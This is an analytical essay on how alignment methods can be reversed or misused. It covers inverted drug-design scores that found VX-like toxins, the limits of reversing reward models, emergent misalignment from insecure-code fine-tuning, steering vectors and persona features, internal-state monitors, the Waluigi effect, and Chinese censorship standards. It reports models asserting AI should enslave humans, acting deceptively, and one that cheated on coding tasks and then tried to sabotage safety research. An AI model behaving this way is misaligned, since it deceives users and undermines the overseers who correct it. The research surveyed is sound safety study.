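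The software proposes new molecules and scores them. Normally a molecule gains points for a predicted medical effect and loses points for predicted toxicity. The team turned the toxicity penalty into a reward. Urbina told Scientific American that the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before". The software, running on a 2015 Mac, produced 40,000 molecules that scored above the team's threshold in less than six hours. They included the nerve agent VX, several other known chemical weapons, and many unfamiliar molecules that the software predicted to be more toxic than VX.

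Urbina, Ekins and their co-authors made none of the molecules and did not assess whether anyone could make them. They showed the details of their approach to reviewers at *Nature Machine Intelligence* but left them out of the short article the journal published in 2022. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, thought they were right to stop there, because they had already shown a potential threat and had a duty not to take it further.

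The experiment has the same structure as the accident at OpenAI. The team reversed the part of the score that concerned harm and kept the parts that made the program's proposals look like real drugs. Reversing those too would presumably have produced the chemical equivalent of gibberish.

The strongest evidence that the reversed score found real toxicity is that the 40,000 molecules included known weapons that were not in the data behind the program. The toxicity of the unfamiliar molecules has only been predicted. Those predictions are the most likely to be wrong, because the molecules were quite unlike the substances the toxicity model had learned from.

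Several specialists thought the demonstration had received too much attention. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. She thought regulation could be premature until somebody showed that the technology made weapons easier to develop. Elana Fertig, of the Johns Hopkins cancer centre, replied that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up their development.

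According to a 2022 column in The Japan Times, AI was unlikely to invent new kinds of poison because it had not yet proved good at inventing new kinds of drugs. The program "merely churns out ideas", and somebody would still have to make and test them. Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* similarly describes the long series of practical problems between a promising molecule and a usable product. These problems are one reason AI had not produced miracle cures, and they would also hold up a poisoner.

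The most detailed criticism, *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022), calls the article an example of "trivial genius". Von Csefalvay thinks almost anybody who has designed drugs by computer already knew that a program for avoiding toxicity could be used to find toxic molecules instead. He adds that no model can reliably predict whether a molecule is feasible or affordable to make, and that governments willing to use chemical weapons have little need for new ones. He considers the chance of a real threat very low. He worries most that alarming headlines will lead to rules that hinder medical research without stopping a determined state.

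Von Csefalvay is probably right that the idea was not new, but this does not weaken the inversion argument. If practitioners had long assumed that a toxicity score could be used to seek toxicity as well as avoid it, then they already accepted that reversing the score takes little effort once it exists. His objection is about how much the article added to the danger, and how much of the work of making a weapon consists of finding a candidate. The experiment cannot answer the second question because that would require making the molecules.

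The practical obstacles also apply less to language models. A laboratory has to make a molecule before it can harm anyone, whereas a threatening letter or a page of propaganda is already the finished product, so there are fewer steps between a reversed language model's output and the harm. However, such text is usually not hard to produce by other means, while a molecule more toxic than VX, if the prediction were correct, would be something no one had before.

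### The limits of reversal

Both reversals produced what the reversed score rewarded. The outcome is less certain for a general-purpose reward model, because it depends on how well the model scores the worst outputs, and reward models get little training on those. In the OpenAI experiments, labellers picked the best of four continuations but didn't record which of the other three was worst. Unless the researchers collected more data during training, all four also came from the reference model, whose output is mostly tolerable. A model trained on the reversed score moves far from such samples and produces the kind of text that the reward model scores least reliably.

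According to the formula, when two answers have the same score, the trained model writes them in the same proportions as the reference model did. Suppose a reward model gives −3 both to a rude reply and to a skilful fraud, because its training data never required it to tell them apart. If the reference model writes a hundred rude replies for every skilful fraud, the reversed model does too. Reversing a score that barely distinguishes between bad answers therefore tends to produce common and rather crude kinds of bad text.

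The reference model also limits what a reversal can do. In the worked example, it wrote the harmful answer 10% of the time. If it had done so only 0.1% of the time, with the dull answer making up the difference, the reversed model would give the harmful answer about 3% of the time instead of 81%. A weaker penalty would raise that 3% somewhat, but it would also produce more gibberish. Keeping a kind of harmful text out of the original training data therefore makes a later reversal less effective, even if a malicious actor obtains the reward model.

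Until recently, hardly anyone had looked at what reward models rank last. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) examined this in ten open-source reward models, nine of them from the top twenty on a public leaderboard. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, depending on the model, including fragments of computer code and stretches of blank space.

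Two models from the same developer ranked words differently, especially at the bottom of the list. One favoured emotional words such as "love" and "wonder", and ranked slurs, swear words and words for violence and suffering last. The other put "freedom" ahead of "love" and gave most of its lowest places to broken pieces of code. Christian and colleagues suggest that the first model reflects training for harmlessness and the second training for helpfulness. A person who reversed these two scores would therefore be aiming for very different outputs.

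Both models also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups. The researchers attribute this to such words appearing disproportionately often in examples that labellers rejected as unsafe. This is a serious fault in a reward model used normally, because the bias can pass into the language models trained with it. It also means that the bottom of the ranking includes words that are not bad, but scored low because of the training examples they appeared in.

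The scores were generally less informative at the low end. In all ten models, most tokens had similar low scores, while a few scored clearly higher. In eight of the ten, the score responded more strongly to differences among pleasant words than among unpleasant ones. Christian and colleagues note that this may suit normal training, which only has to identify what is best. They suspect it comes partly from asking labellers which response is better and never which is worse. Reversed training would have to rely on the least detailed part of the scale.

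Next, the researchers changed the question to "What, in one word, is the worst thing ever?" Many tokens scored badly on both this question and the "best" version, since a fragment of code is a poor answer to either, and a few evasive words such as "depends" did well on both. The two sets of scores were therefore not simple opposites. Unpleasant words now tended to score higher than pleasant ones, because they fit the question. Reversing this score would produce a model that tends to name something pleasant when asked for the worst thing ever, which is wrong but more contrary than dangerous.

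Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. For the "worst" question, this remained true in eight of the ten models after the researchers controlled for how pleasant the words were. A reversed score would therefore push a model towards rare words for reasons unrelated to morality, and only the penalty would keep the text coherent.

These experiments used single-token answers, unlike the full replies that reward models are trained on, so some of the disorder at the bottom of the ranking may come from the test itself. Similar biases did appear in longer sequences, though. The KL penalty would also rule out many of the oddest items, since a reference model rarely answers a question with broken code. The findings call into question the assumption that the lowest score marks the greatest harm.

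Reversing a score doesn't necessarily produce the opposite of the behaviour it rewarded. Good advice about a pension has to be true, relevant, complete and clear. Advice that fails on any of these is bad, and the different failures have only a low score in common. A reward model trained on such judgements learns which replies are good, but the reply it scores lowest could be bad in any number of ways. With GPT-2, for example, the lowest-rated continuations of a happy story were sexually explicit instead of sad, because of a line in the raters' instructions.

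A predictor of one specific harm avoids most of these difficulties. The makers of a toxicity model have to train it on examples of toxic substances and check that it recognises them. More and less toxic are also real opposites on a single scale. The drug generator was therefore probably a better target for reversal than a model of everything people like in an answer would have been. The closest equivalent in alignment research is a classifier trained on many examples of one kind of dangerous content in order to detect it. A reward model with a large share of harmlessness training falls somewhere in between, as the one that ranked violence last suggests.

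## Whether better aligned models are easier to misalign

To reverse a score, an adversary has to obtain it or recover it from a pair of models, then pay for another round of training. West and Aydin claim more broadly that alignment training makes the model itself easier to misalign. Training sharpens a model's distinction between good and bad. Once the model represents that distinction separately from everything else, they argue, an adversary can reverse whether it behaves well or badly and leave its other abilities intact. They call this the AI alignment paradox. If they are right, each improvement in alignment strengthens the third premise of the inversion argument, that reversal requires few resources.

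In *There and Back Again*, West and Aydin (2024) write that "more virtuous AI is more easily made vicious". In the *Communications of the ACM* version, they write that such AI "may be more easily made vicious". They also add "may" to many of the other claims, though the figure caption keeps the original wording. The caution is sensible, since neither version reports its own experiment comparing better and worse aligned models.

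### Two clusters of internal states

West and Aydin describe three forms of the paradox. In two of them, the adversary manipulates either the model's prompts or its finished answers without changing its internals. The third is geometric and shows most clearly why a sharp distinction might be a weakness.

Let v(x) be the list of activations inside a model just before it answers a question x. In West and Aydin's Putin example, the answer could be neutral or favourable. They assume that the two internal states differ by roughly the same vector, c, whatever the question:

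v⁺(x) ≈ v(x) + c

Here v⁺(x) is the state that leads to the favourable answer. Adding the steering vector c turns a neutral answer into a favourable one, and subtracting c turns it into a hostile one. How reliably this works depends on how the states are arranged. In a strongly aligned model, they suggest, acceptable and unacceptable states form two separate groups, so a single shift moves nearly every acceptable state into the unacceptable group. In a weakly aligned model the groups overlap, and some states still produce acceptable answers after the same shift.

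As a toy case, suppose a model's internal states vary along a single line, with good states centred on −3 and bad states on +3. Both groups follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, and the model misbehaves whenever its state is above the midpoint, 0. An adversary pushes every good state upwards by a fixed amount.

| Size of push | Good states past the midpoint, spread 1 | Good states past the midpoint, spread 3 |
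|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 16% |
| 2 | 16% | 37% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 84% |

The paradox holds with a push of 6. The tightly grouped model behaves badly almost every time, while the loosely grouped one still behaves well in 16% of cases.

The top row also gives the error rate of a monitor that reads the model's internal state and raises an alarm when that state is above the midpoint. With a spread of 3, it wrongly flags 16% of good states and misses 16% of bad ones. With a spread of 1, both errors fall to 0.1%. The separation that makes the adversary's large push reliable therefore makes the defender's monitor equally reliable.

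The result reverses for small pushes. A push of 2 sends 37% of the loosely grouped states past the midpoint but only 16% of the tightly grouped ones, so the sharper model is harder to misalign by accident or with a weak attack. It becomes easier to misalign only when the push exceeds half the distance between the groups. The toy case keeps that distance fixed. If alignment training moves the groups further apart as well as tightening them, the adversary needs a bigger push, and strong steering tends to make text incoherent.

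The separation therefore favours the developer of a closed model, who can run the monitor while outsiders cannot apply the push, but favours the adversary once the weights are public.

### Broad misbehaviour from a narrow task

In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported a result that looked much like flipping the sign of a model's values. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on a small dataset) to answer coding requests with insecure code and not mention the flaws. *On Emergent Misalignment*, by thezvi, recounts that they made the model for a project on whether language models can describe their own learned habits. The model gave itself low scores when asked whether it was aligned with human values, so they tried it on questions unrelated to programming. It asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. The researchers called the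 effect emergent misalignment.

In the control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect. Nor did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class, which suggests that the model was responding more to the malice the code implied than to the code itself. When the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only after a trigger, the broader misbehaviour also appeared only after the trigger.

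Another control compared these models with jailbroken ones, which accept harmful requests, and the two behaved differently. This is the distinction between inversion and removal, since the insecure-code model sometimes volunteers harmful responses to users who don't want them.

The model gave misaligned answers only some of the time. The best-known figure, 20%, comes from eight questions that the researchers selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. A model with completely inverted values would give misaligned answers far more often.

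Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, thought the result was possibly the best AI news of the year so far. He reasoned that if teaching a model to write bad code makes it bad in other ways, the model must have linked many good things, including secure code, to one central distinction between good and evil. That was better than he had expected from current training. It also fits West and Aydin's argument, because an adversary would have only one distinction to flip. However, the experiment started from models that were already aligned, so it shows that such models can be misaligned but not whether less aligned ones would have been harder to misalign.

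### Finding the direction

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the distinction inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They first produced the effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, each with its own direction. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most in the misaligned models, steered GPT-4o with each, and identified the ten that controlled misalignment best.

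The strongest of the ten responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that subtraction worked almost completely on the model trained on insecure code but less well on one trained to give bad legal advice.

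So far this resembles West and Aydin's steering vector. OpenAI's later post *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines features whose activity falls as a model becomes misaligned. Turning some of these features back up re-aligned the model, but turning down many of the most effective ones did little to misalign a healthy model. A single axis from good to bad cannot account for this, because any direction that re-aligns the model along such an axis should misalign it when reversed.

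Wang and colleagues also repeated their experiments on "helpful-only" versions of OpenAI's models, which had never learned to refuse harmful requests. If safety training made a model easier to misalign, these versions should have been more resistant. When trained to imitate bad answers, the helpful-only version of GPT-4o became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, to give bad answers, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one.

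The researchers suspect that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers. That fits the formula for a reversed score, in which training can only amplify answers the model already sometimes gives. A safety-trained model starts out giving fewer harmful answers, so training has less to amplify.

This is evidence against the paradox, but it mainly concerns the effect of teaching a model to refuse. A helpful-only model has still had a great deal of training in following instructions, so the comparison is little evidence about the effect of alignment training as a whole. The helpful-only GPT-4o was also slightly misaligned before any bad training, scoring 7% on OpenAI's measure.

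The same study supports the defender's half of the toy case. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad data, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active with as little as 5% bad data, when the model's misalignment score was still 0%. The model gave misaligned answers only when bad data made up at least 25% of the mixture for health advice and 75% for code. A developer watching the feature would have had a warning well before the model began giving misaligned answers.

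### Adding a bad direction on purpose

Anthropic's researchers have used a steering vector for a harmful trait to keep a model well behaved. *Persona vectors* (2025) describes their automated method for finding a trait's steering vector from a written description of the trait. The researchers focused on three traits (evil, insincere flattery and making up facts) in two small open-weight models. Adding the "evil" vector made a model start talking about unethical acts.

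They then built datasets that gave the models these traits. One consisted of wrong answers to mathematics questions, and models trained on it became more evil and less truthful. Subtracting the vector after training removed much of the bad trait but also made the models less capable.

The researchers got better results by adding the evil vector during training, while the model was learning from the bad data. Anthropic compares this procedure to a vaccine. Training changes a model's weights to make its answers match the data more closely, and becoming more evil is one way to match bad data. Because the vector already made the model more evil, the weights didn't have to change as much in that direction, and the models largely kept their good behaviour. Their scores on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge, hardly fell.

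West and Aydin argue that adversaries can use a precise good-bad vector to misalign a model. In this experiment, the developer used such a vector to make training on bad data less harmful. The researchers tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and controlled the whole training run. The data was bad either by accident or because they had made it so. An adversary who trains the model himself would leave out the protective vector.

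### A thousand pairs with the wrong answer preferred

The paradox should hold for reward models if it holds anywhere, since their only job is to separate good answers from bad. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) tested two strong open reward models whose developers had trained them on 26 million preference pairs. Puri and Prakash trained each model further on 1,000 pairs of answers to medical or financial questions. Each pair had one sound answer and one plausible but harmful answer, with the harmful one labelled as better.

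Puri and Prakash then tested the reward models on 799 new pairs from eight fields, including law, careers and sport. A different AI model wrote these pairs, so recognising the style of the training examples would not have helped. For comparison, they used the same 1,000 pairs to train the two language models that the reward models were built from. They trained one copy of each to imitate the harmful answers and another by direct preference optimization, which uses both answers in a pair.

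| Model family and subject of the pairs | Language model, untrained | Language model, imitation | Language model, preference pairs | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, financial | 24.8% | 56.1% | 71.2% | 95.5% |
| Llama, medical | 24.8% | 54.2% | 66.8% | 87.6% |
| Qwen, financial | 22.5% | 47.4% | 30.9% | 95.7% |
| Qwen, medical | 22.5% | 46.3% | 30.0% | 91.5% |

The figures give the share of test pairs in which the model favoured the harmful answer. Puri and Prakash also report 97.6% for the Llama reward model trained on financial advice. Both reward models started at 0%, so the models that were best at telling good advice from bad shifted the most towards harmful answers, as the paradox predicts.

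However, the comparison has a serious weakness because it measures the two kinds of model differently. For the reward models, Puri and Prakash checked which answer scored higher. A language model gives no score, so they checked which answer it was more likely to write, adjusting for length. That likelihood depends on wording and fluency as well as values, and a thousand examples may not shift it much. The reward models may therefore have flipped further because of how they produce their output, not because they were better aligned. A cleaner test would train several reward models to different levels of accuracy and give each the same harmful pairs.

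The reversal was also far from complete. Before training, the Llama reward model scored sound answers about 37 points above harmful ones on average. Afterwards it scored harmful answers higher, but by only about 3 points. On pairs of answers to the eight open-ended questions from the work on insecure code, it favoured the harmful answer in 17% of cases after medical training and 37% after financial training, so it still mostly preferred good answers there. Its score on the safety part of a standard benchmark fell by between 7 and 11 points, but its judgement there did not reverse. The model seems to have learned to prefer plausible bad advice, which is a much narrower change than learning to prefer harmful answers in general.

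The way the change happened does not match West and Aydin's geometry well either. Puri and Prakash measured the angle between the internal states for sound and harmful answers at the point where the reward model computes its score. In the Llama model, the angle shrank from 27.6 degrees to 3.5. Most of the shrinking had happened after 10 of 63 training steps, but the model still preferred sound answers at that point. A further turn of a few degrees later put harmful answers ahead. West and Aydin describe an adversary exploiting a wide gap between good and bad states, whereas in this experiment training closed most of the gap before the preference reversed.

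To check whether the harmful content caused the shrinking, Puri and Prakash trained another copy to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers. The angle shrank just as much, but the copy favoured harmful advice in only 9.5% of test pairs. The shrinking therefore came from the narrow training, and the reversal from the harmful labels. They have not shown that a reversal needs the shrinking. The Llama language model trained on preference pairs came to favour harmful answers even though its angle grew from 19 degrees to more than 50. They also have not shown that training a language model with a flipped reward model would make it harmful, though other work on reinforcement learning makes this plausible.

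### Stronger models and better starting points

Several people have claimed that emergent misalignment gets worse as models improve. Zershaaneh Qureshi asked Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, about this in an interview for the *80,000 Hours Podcast* recorded in mid-2026. According to the published summary, stronger models are more vulnerable than weaker ones. Evans was more careful in the interview, saying that the effect of a model's strength was not well understood and that bigger models were at least not avoiding the problem.

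He was more definite about the consequences of misalignment. A weak model that becomes misaligned may express sympathy for Hitler, but a strong one can do damage. Anthropic found that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to try to sabotage safety research in a real codebase. A stronger model may therefore be more dangerous once misaligned, even if it is no easier to misalign.

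Schreiber and Goldstein provide the most systematic evidence on size. They trained GPT-4o and 12 open models from four families on insecure code, and matching copies on secure code. Each trained model then completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another AI model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. One opening was about what the speaker would do after being betrayed by someone they trusted. A copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described a revenge killing.

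GPT-4o became misaligned, as in the original work, but only 2 of the 12 open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, did so in both of their training runs. Across all the models, larger ones tended to show a stronger effect (r = 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). In most cases the models learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned, and stopping training early prevented the broad misalignment while keeping, on average, 93% of that skill.

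The best support for the paradox is their finding that models that were better aligned at the start lost more alignment (r = −0.60), even after controlling for size. They also compared two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1, one with post-training and one without. In the post-trained version, the insecure copy scored 3.1 points below the secure one in one run and 4.4 points below in the other. In the version without post-training, the gaps were 1.3 points, which was not statistically significant, and 2.3 points. Both versions have 671 billion parameters, so size cannot explain the difference.

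But a model whose score falls further is not necessarily easier to misalign. The paradox is about how much effort it takes to misalign a model, while Schreiber and Goldstein gave every model the same number of examples and measured how far its score fell. A model that starts with a high score has more room to fall, and one that already writes unpleasant completions cannot get much worse. Schreiber and Goldstein also acknowledge that some models may react more strongly to any fine-tuning.

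Their result appears to conflict with that of Wang and colleagues, who found that safety training made models no easier to misalign. Both results can be right if different parts of post-training have different effects. The DeepSeek version without post-training had no settled assistant character, while OpenAI's helpful-only models did. Perhaps a model with one consistent character can be misaligned all at once, because everything it writes comes from that character, while teaching the character to refuse harmful requests adds little to the risk. This is a guess that nobody seems to have tested.

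*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on how robust the phenomenon is. In its experiments, narrow training did cause broad misbehaviour, but the result was very sensitive to minor features of the data. The models also seemed to recover almost at once when given a few good examples, but this was largely an effect of how long the example responses were. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

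That finding is a reason for caution about OpenAI's report that 120 examples of secure code were enough to bring misaligned GPT-4o back to about 0% misalignment. Evans has a related worry, because his team found that after such repairs, models often behave well in ordinary tests but misbehave again in situations resembling the original bad training. Models are clearly easy to push in both directions, but a model that scores 0% on a test may not be fully realigned.

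Measuring misalignment is a problem across the literature. Most studies ask another AI model to judge answers to a few dozen questions or fewer, and the measured rate of misalignment changes with the questions, the judge and the cut-off score. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a larger test from 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery, discrimination and hostility to humans. They applied it to eight open-weight models and 13 training datasets, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways. Claims that one model is "more misaligned" than another, or that better aligned models are easier to misalign, may therefore depend on which behaviours the researcher counts.

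### Whether alignment training creates the distinction

West and Aydin assume that alignment training teaches a model to distinguish sharply between good and bad. The rival explanation is that the model learns this earlier, from ordinary text. Novels, news reports and online arguments are full of good and bad people, and a model that predicts such text well has to keep track of which kind is speaking. On this view, alignment training selects a character the model could already play.

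Much of the evidence on persona features favours the rival explanation. Wang and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoder on text resembling GPT-4o's pretraining data, and the resulting features still controlled the finished model. The passages that most activate the toxic persona feature include a German fighter pilot's overheard boasts and a fan fiction character's scheming. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did similar work on four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering with single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and returned misaligned models to nearly normal behaviour. They also searched a million web documents for the origins of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Lu and colleagues had already found that the main direction separating the assistant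 from other characters exists before post-training.

The range of the misbehaviour also suggests that the model did not merely reverse its post-training. As thezvi argues, the insecure-code model did many evil things that OpenAI would not have had to train it to avoid. Training on sequences containing numbers like 666 produced some misalignment too, which a reversal of post-training would not explain. In another experiment by Evans's team, a model trained on harmless biographical details that together fitted Hitler began to identify as Hitler and express his political views. The same approach worked with early American presidents. The model must have learned about these people in pretraining.

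Evans suggests that training on a narrow task has such broad effects because hardly any text describes an assistant that is kind and honest about everything except Python code. A generally malicious assistant is a much more familiar character, so training a model to write sabotaged code is more likely to produce that character.

If this is right, the paradox is a much weaker argument against alignment research. Without that research, the training text would still contain villains, and an adversary could still find the direction that leads to them. Alignment might still tighten the clusters. The DeepSeek comparison is consistent with that, and so is the possibility that a model learns the distinction between good and bad in pretraining, and post-training makes where it falls on that distinction more consistent. Researchers could test this by measuring how well separated good and bad internal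 states are before and after post-training, and whether any increase in separation makes steering more reliable.

### The Waluigi effect

Writers on alignment had a version of this idea before there was much evidence for it. The "Waluigi effect", named after the spiteful counterpart of the video-game character Luigi, is a 2023 conjecture that training a model to have a good quality makes it easier to draw out the exact opposite. The proposed reasons are that describing an honest assistant requires saying what it must not do, and that the model has learned from fiction that upright characters often have a wicked double or turn out to be villains in disguise. Another part of the conjecture is that once the double has appeared in a conversation, the model is unlikely to return to the original character.

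When the insecure-code result came out, the essayist Gwern asked whether it was "hard evidence at last for a Waluigi effect". It was evidence for part of the conjecture, because it showed that a small amount of training can bring out a broadly bad character. The research on persona features supports the idea that fiction is one source of that character.

The evidence fits the claim about exact opposites less well. Besides the toxic persona, the ten features that Wang and colleagues found include several kinds of sarcasm, scathing reviews and understatement, and different bad datasets activated different mixtures of them. Models trained on insecure code tended to mention control and privacy violations, while those trained on bad advice tended to give more bad advice. The opposite of a helpful assistant would be a single character, but these models took on several characters. As thezvi notes,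 GPT-4o had also learned many useful habits that are neither good nor evil, and those did not seem to reverse.

The double has also not proved especially permanent. Betley and colleagues' models sometimes behaved well and sometimes badly, and further training could restore good behaviour, at least in ordinary tests. These results do not refute the conjecture, because they concern trained models and the conjecture was about single conversations. Its central claim, that good training makes the bad character easier to reach, is the same as West and Aydin's and equally untested.

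### The missing experiment

No study described here tests whether equally capable models become easier to misalign as they become better aligned. Researchers could test this by training several versions of one pretrained model with increasing amounts of alignment training, while keeping them equally good at ordinary tasks. They would then apply the same kind of harmful pressure to each version and record how much it took to reach a fixed level of misbehaviour. Each version would need a control trained on harmless data, as in Schreiber and Goldstein's work, and the test would have to cover several kinds of misbehaviour. Recording how well a monitor detects the change in each version would show whether the defender gains as much as the adversary.

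Keeping capability fixed is the hard part, because the training that makes a model helpful also makes it more capable in practice. Wang and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing versions with and without safety training, but that comparison covers only one part of alignment.

If the paradox holds, models will become easier to misalign as alignment improves. If the distinction comes from pretraining and alignment adds nothing to it, the difficulty should stay about the same, and OpenAI's reinforcement learning result suggests that it could even increase. A decrease would matter most for models that are hard to misalign now. Open-weight models are already so easy to misalign that making it easier would make little practical difference to someone who wanted to misuse one.

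## The same methods in the service of censors and other bad principals

Anyone who inverts a value function has to aim for the bottom of its ranking, where reward models are least accurate. Redirection, which trains the reward model on different preferences, avoids this problem. A censor who wants a model to keep quiet about a massacre can hire labellers who prefer silence on that subject and train the reward model on their judgements in the usual way. The approved answers then rank at the top, where preference training works well, so the sign of the reward doesn't have to change. The formula for the best model contains a score, a reference model and β, and it works the same way whoever supplied the judgements behind the score.

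### The bad principal problem

Guest and colleagues call the resulting danger the bad principal problem. The principal is the person or body whose intentions a system follows, a term borrowed from economics, where it means someone who delegates work to another. If the principal wants to misuse the system, aligning it better does harm by helping them do so. Their example is a totalitarian government that uses AI for mass surveillance or to entrench its power. Alignment makes the system more useful to such a government and safer for it to rely on, since even a dictator has reason to hesitate over a system that might cause a catastrophe.

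Better alignment can make a model more dangerous only when its principal is the one who misuses it. Most discussion of how people might misuse GPT-4 was about its users, whereas its principal was OpenAI. Better alignment with the principal reduces misuse by users.

Guest and colleagues mainly propose preventing malicious actors from building powerful systems or obtaining the weights of other developers' systems. Governments could, for example, license developers and control access to very large computing clusters. These measures might work against a criminal group or a reckless company. But if the bad principal is the government, licensing gives it more control over what models output. Guest and colleagues acknowledge that restricting access to computing resources could concentrate power.

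### Three layers of control

Ball and Hackemann (2026) address this kind of principal in *The Alignment Community Is Unintentionally Building A Censor's Toolkit*, presented at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They describe the threat of a person deliberately misusing alignment methods, rather than of an AI system ending up with the wrong goals. They focus on governments and the companies that build the largest models, because only these can set a model's values for millions of people at once.

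All alignment suppresses or changes some output, so Ball and Hackemann need a way to tell misuse from ordinary safety work. A developer can use the same technique to stop a model from explaining how to make a bomb or from discussing a historical event. Ball and Hackemann count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression and access to information. They also include uses that serve the private interests of a few powerful actors to the detriment of billions of users who can neither see the decision nor challenge it. They accept that societies disagree about cases such as the limits of hate speech.

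The human rights test is reasonably clear, since nearly every state has formally committed itself to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The other test is harder to apply because most commercial decisions about a model serve its owner's private interests, so the result depends largely on how much users can find out.

A developer can control a model by filtering the text it first learns from, training it on preferences or written guidelines, or adding controls while it runs. Ball and Hackemann rate these three stages by what a misuser would need and how deep the change goes. The ratings are their judgements and not measurements.

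| | Filtering pretraining data | Training on preferences or guidelines | Controls at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Pretraining pipeline | Model weights | Running system |
| Computing power | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Skill | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

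Filtering training data is the censor's most powerful tool because a model that has never read about an event cannot describe it unless somebody supplies the facts later. Filtering is also a good defence against inversion, since it makes a later inversion less effective.

Preference training needs less computing power. A censor would recruit sympathetic labellers and choose which comparisons to collect. Using written guidelines takes even less work, because the censor can edit the document and have a language model produce new rankings from it. Ball and Hackemann note that changes made at this stage are shallower than those made by filtering, and that further training can remove them.

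Run-time controls include the system prompt (instructions the model reads before the user's message) and classifiers that check the model's inputs and outputs. They don't affect what the model knows, but an owner can change or withdraw them immediately.

### What the Chinese regulator requires

China uses all three layers. Rules from August 2023 require AI-generated content to conform to "socialist core values", and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, must approve most generative models before release. *Communist AI?* (Davies, 2024) cites a Financial Times report that the regulator reviews models from start-ups as well as large companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a passage from the same report about a company that passed on its second attempt, after months of "guessing and adjusting".

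The best-known figures come from a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report, which cites unnamed "people familiar with the matter". According to the report, companies must prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether a model gives safe answers. A second list has 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model is meant to refuse, about half of which concern political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) and Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024) both quote this passage, and Ball and Hackemann repeat the numbers accurately.

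The reported figures are at least ten times the published minimums. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, recommends at least 2,000 test questions and at least 500 that a model should refuse. Both sets of figures could be right, since a regulator can ask for more than the standard's minimum in practice.

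The written rules also put less weight on politics. The refusal questions must include at least 20 on each of 17 kinds of risk. Only three of the 17 are plainly political: subverting the state, harming national security or the country's image, and separatism. A company could meet the minimum with about one political question in eight. If the Journal's figure of one half is correct, the regulator cares more about politics than the standard suggests.

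A filter that blocked all political questions would fail the standard's test of refusals. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the questions on the refusal list, but no more than 5% of those on a list of questions it should answer, which must include some about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. A company therefore has to teach its model to distinguish between permitted and forbidden questions on the same subject, and presumably to give acceptable answers to the permitted ones. Developers elsewhere have the same technical problem when they want a model to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones that resemble them, so progress in either setting is likely to help in the other.

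The standard covers every layer in Ball and Hackemann's table. Companies must reject any data source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", and then filter the rest. They are supposed to correct unsafe answers by further training, including reinforcement learning. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, also recommended this in its earlier *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). While the service is running, keyword lists and classifiers check what users type. The Journal reported that companies must stop serving anyone who asks three improper questions in a row or five in a day.

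Much of the standard would be unremarkable in other countries. Its 31 risks include sex discrimination, disclosure of personal information and damage to people's health. The standard lists promoting terrorism and inciting people to overthrow the socialist system under one heading. A single classifier built to cover the whole list would be both a safety measure and a censorship tool, which supports Ball and Hackemann's claim that the methods suit any purpose. DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud company and Tsinghua University were among the organisations that helped draft the standard. The American research centre that published the English translation doubts whether the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter parts, given how fast Chinese companies release new models.

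The government has also produced its own materials. The People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training models. The Decoder's *China tests "Xi Jinping LLM" as a politically aligned language model* reports that an institute under the regulator built a model based on President Xi Jinping's philosophy.

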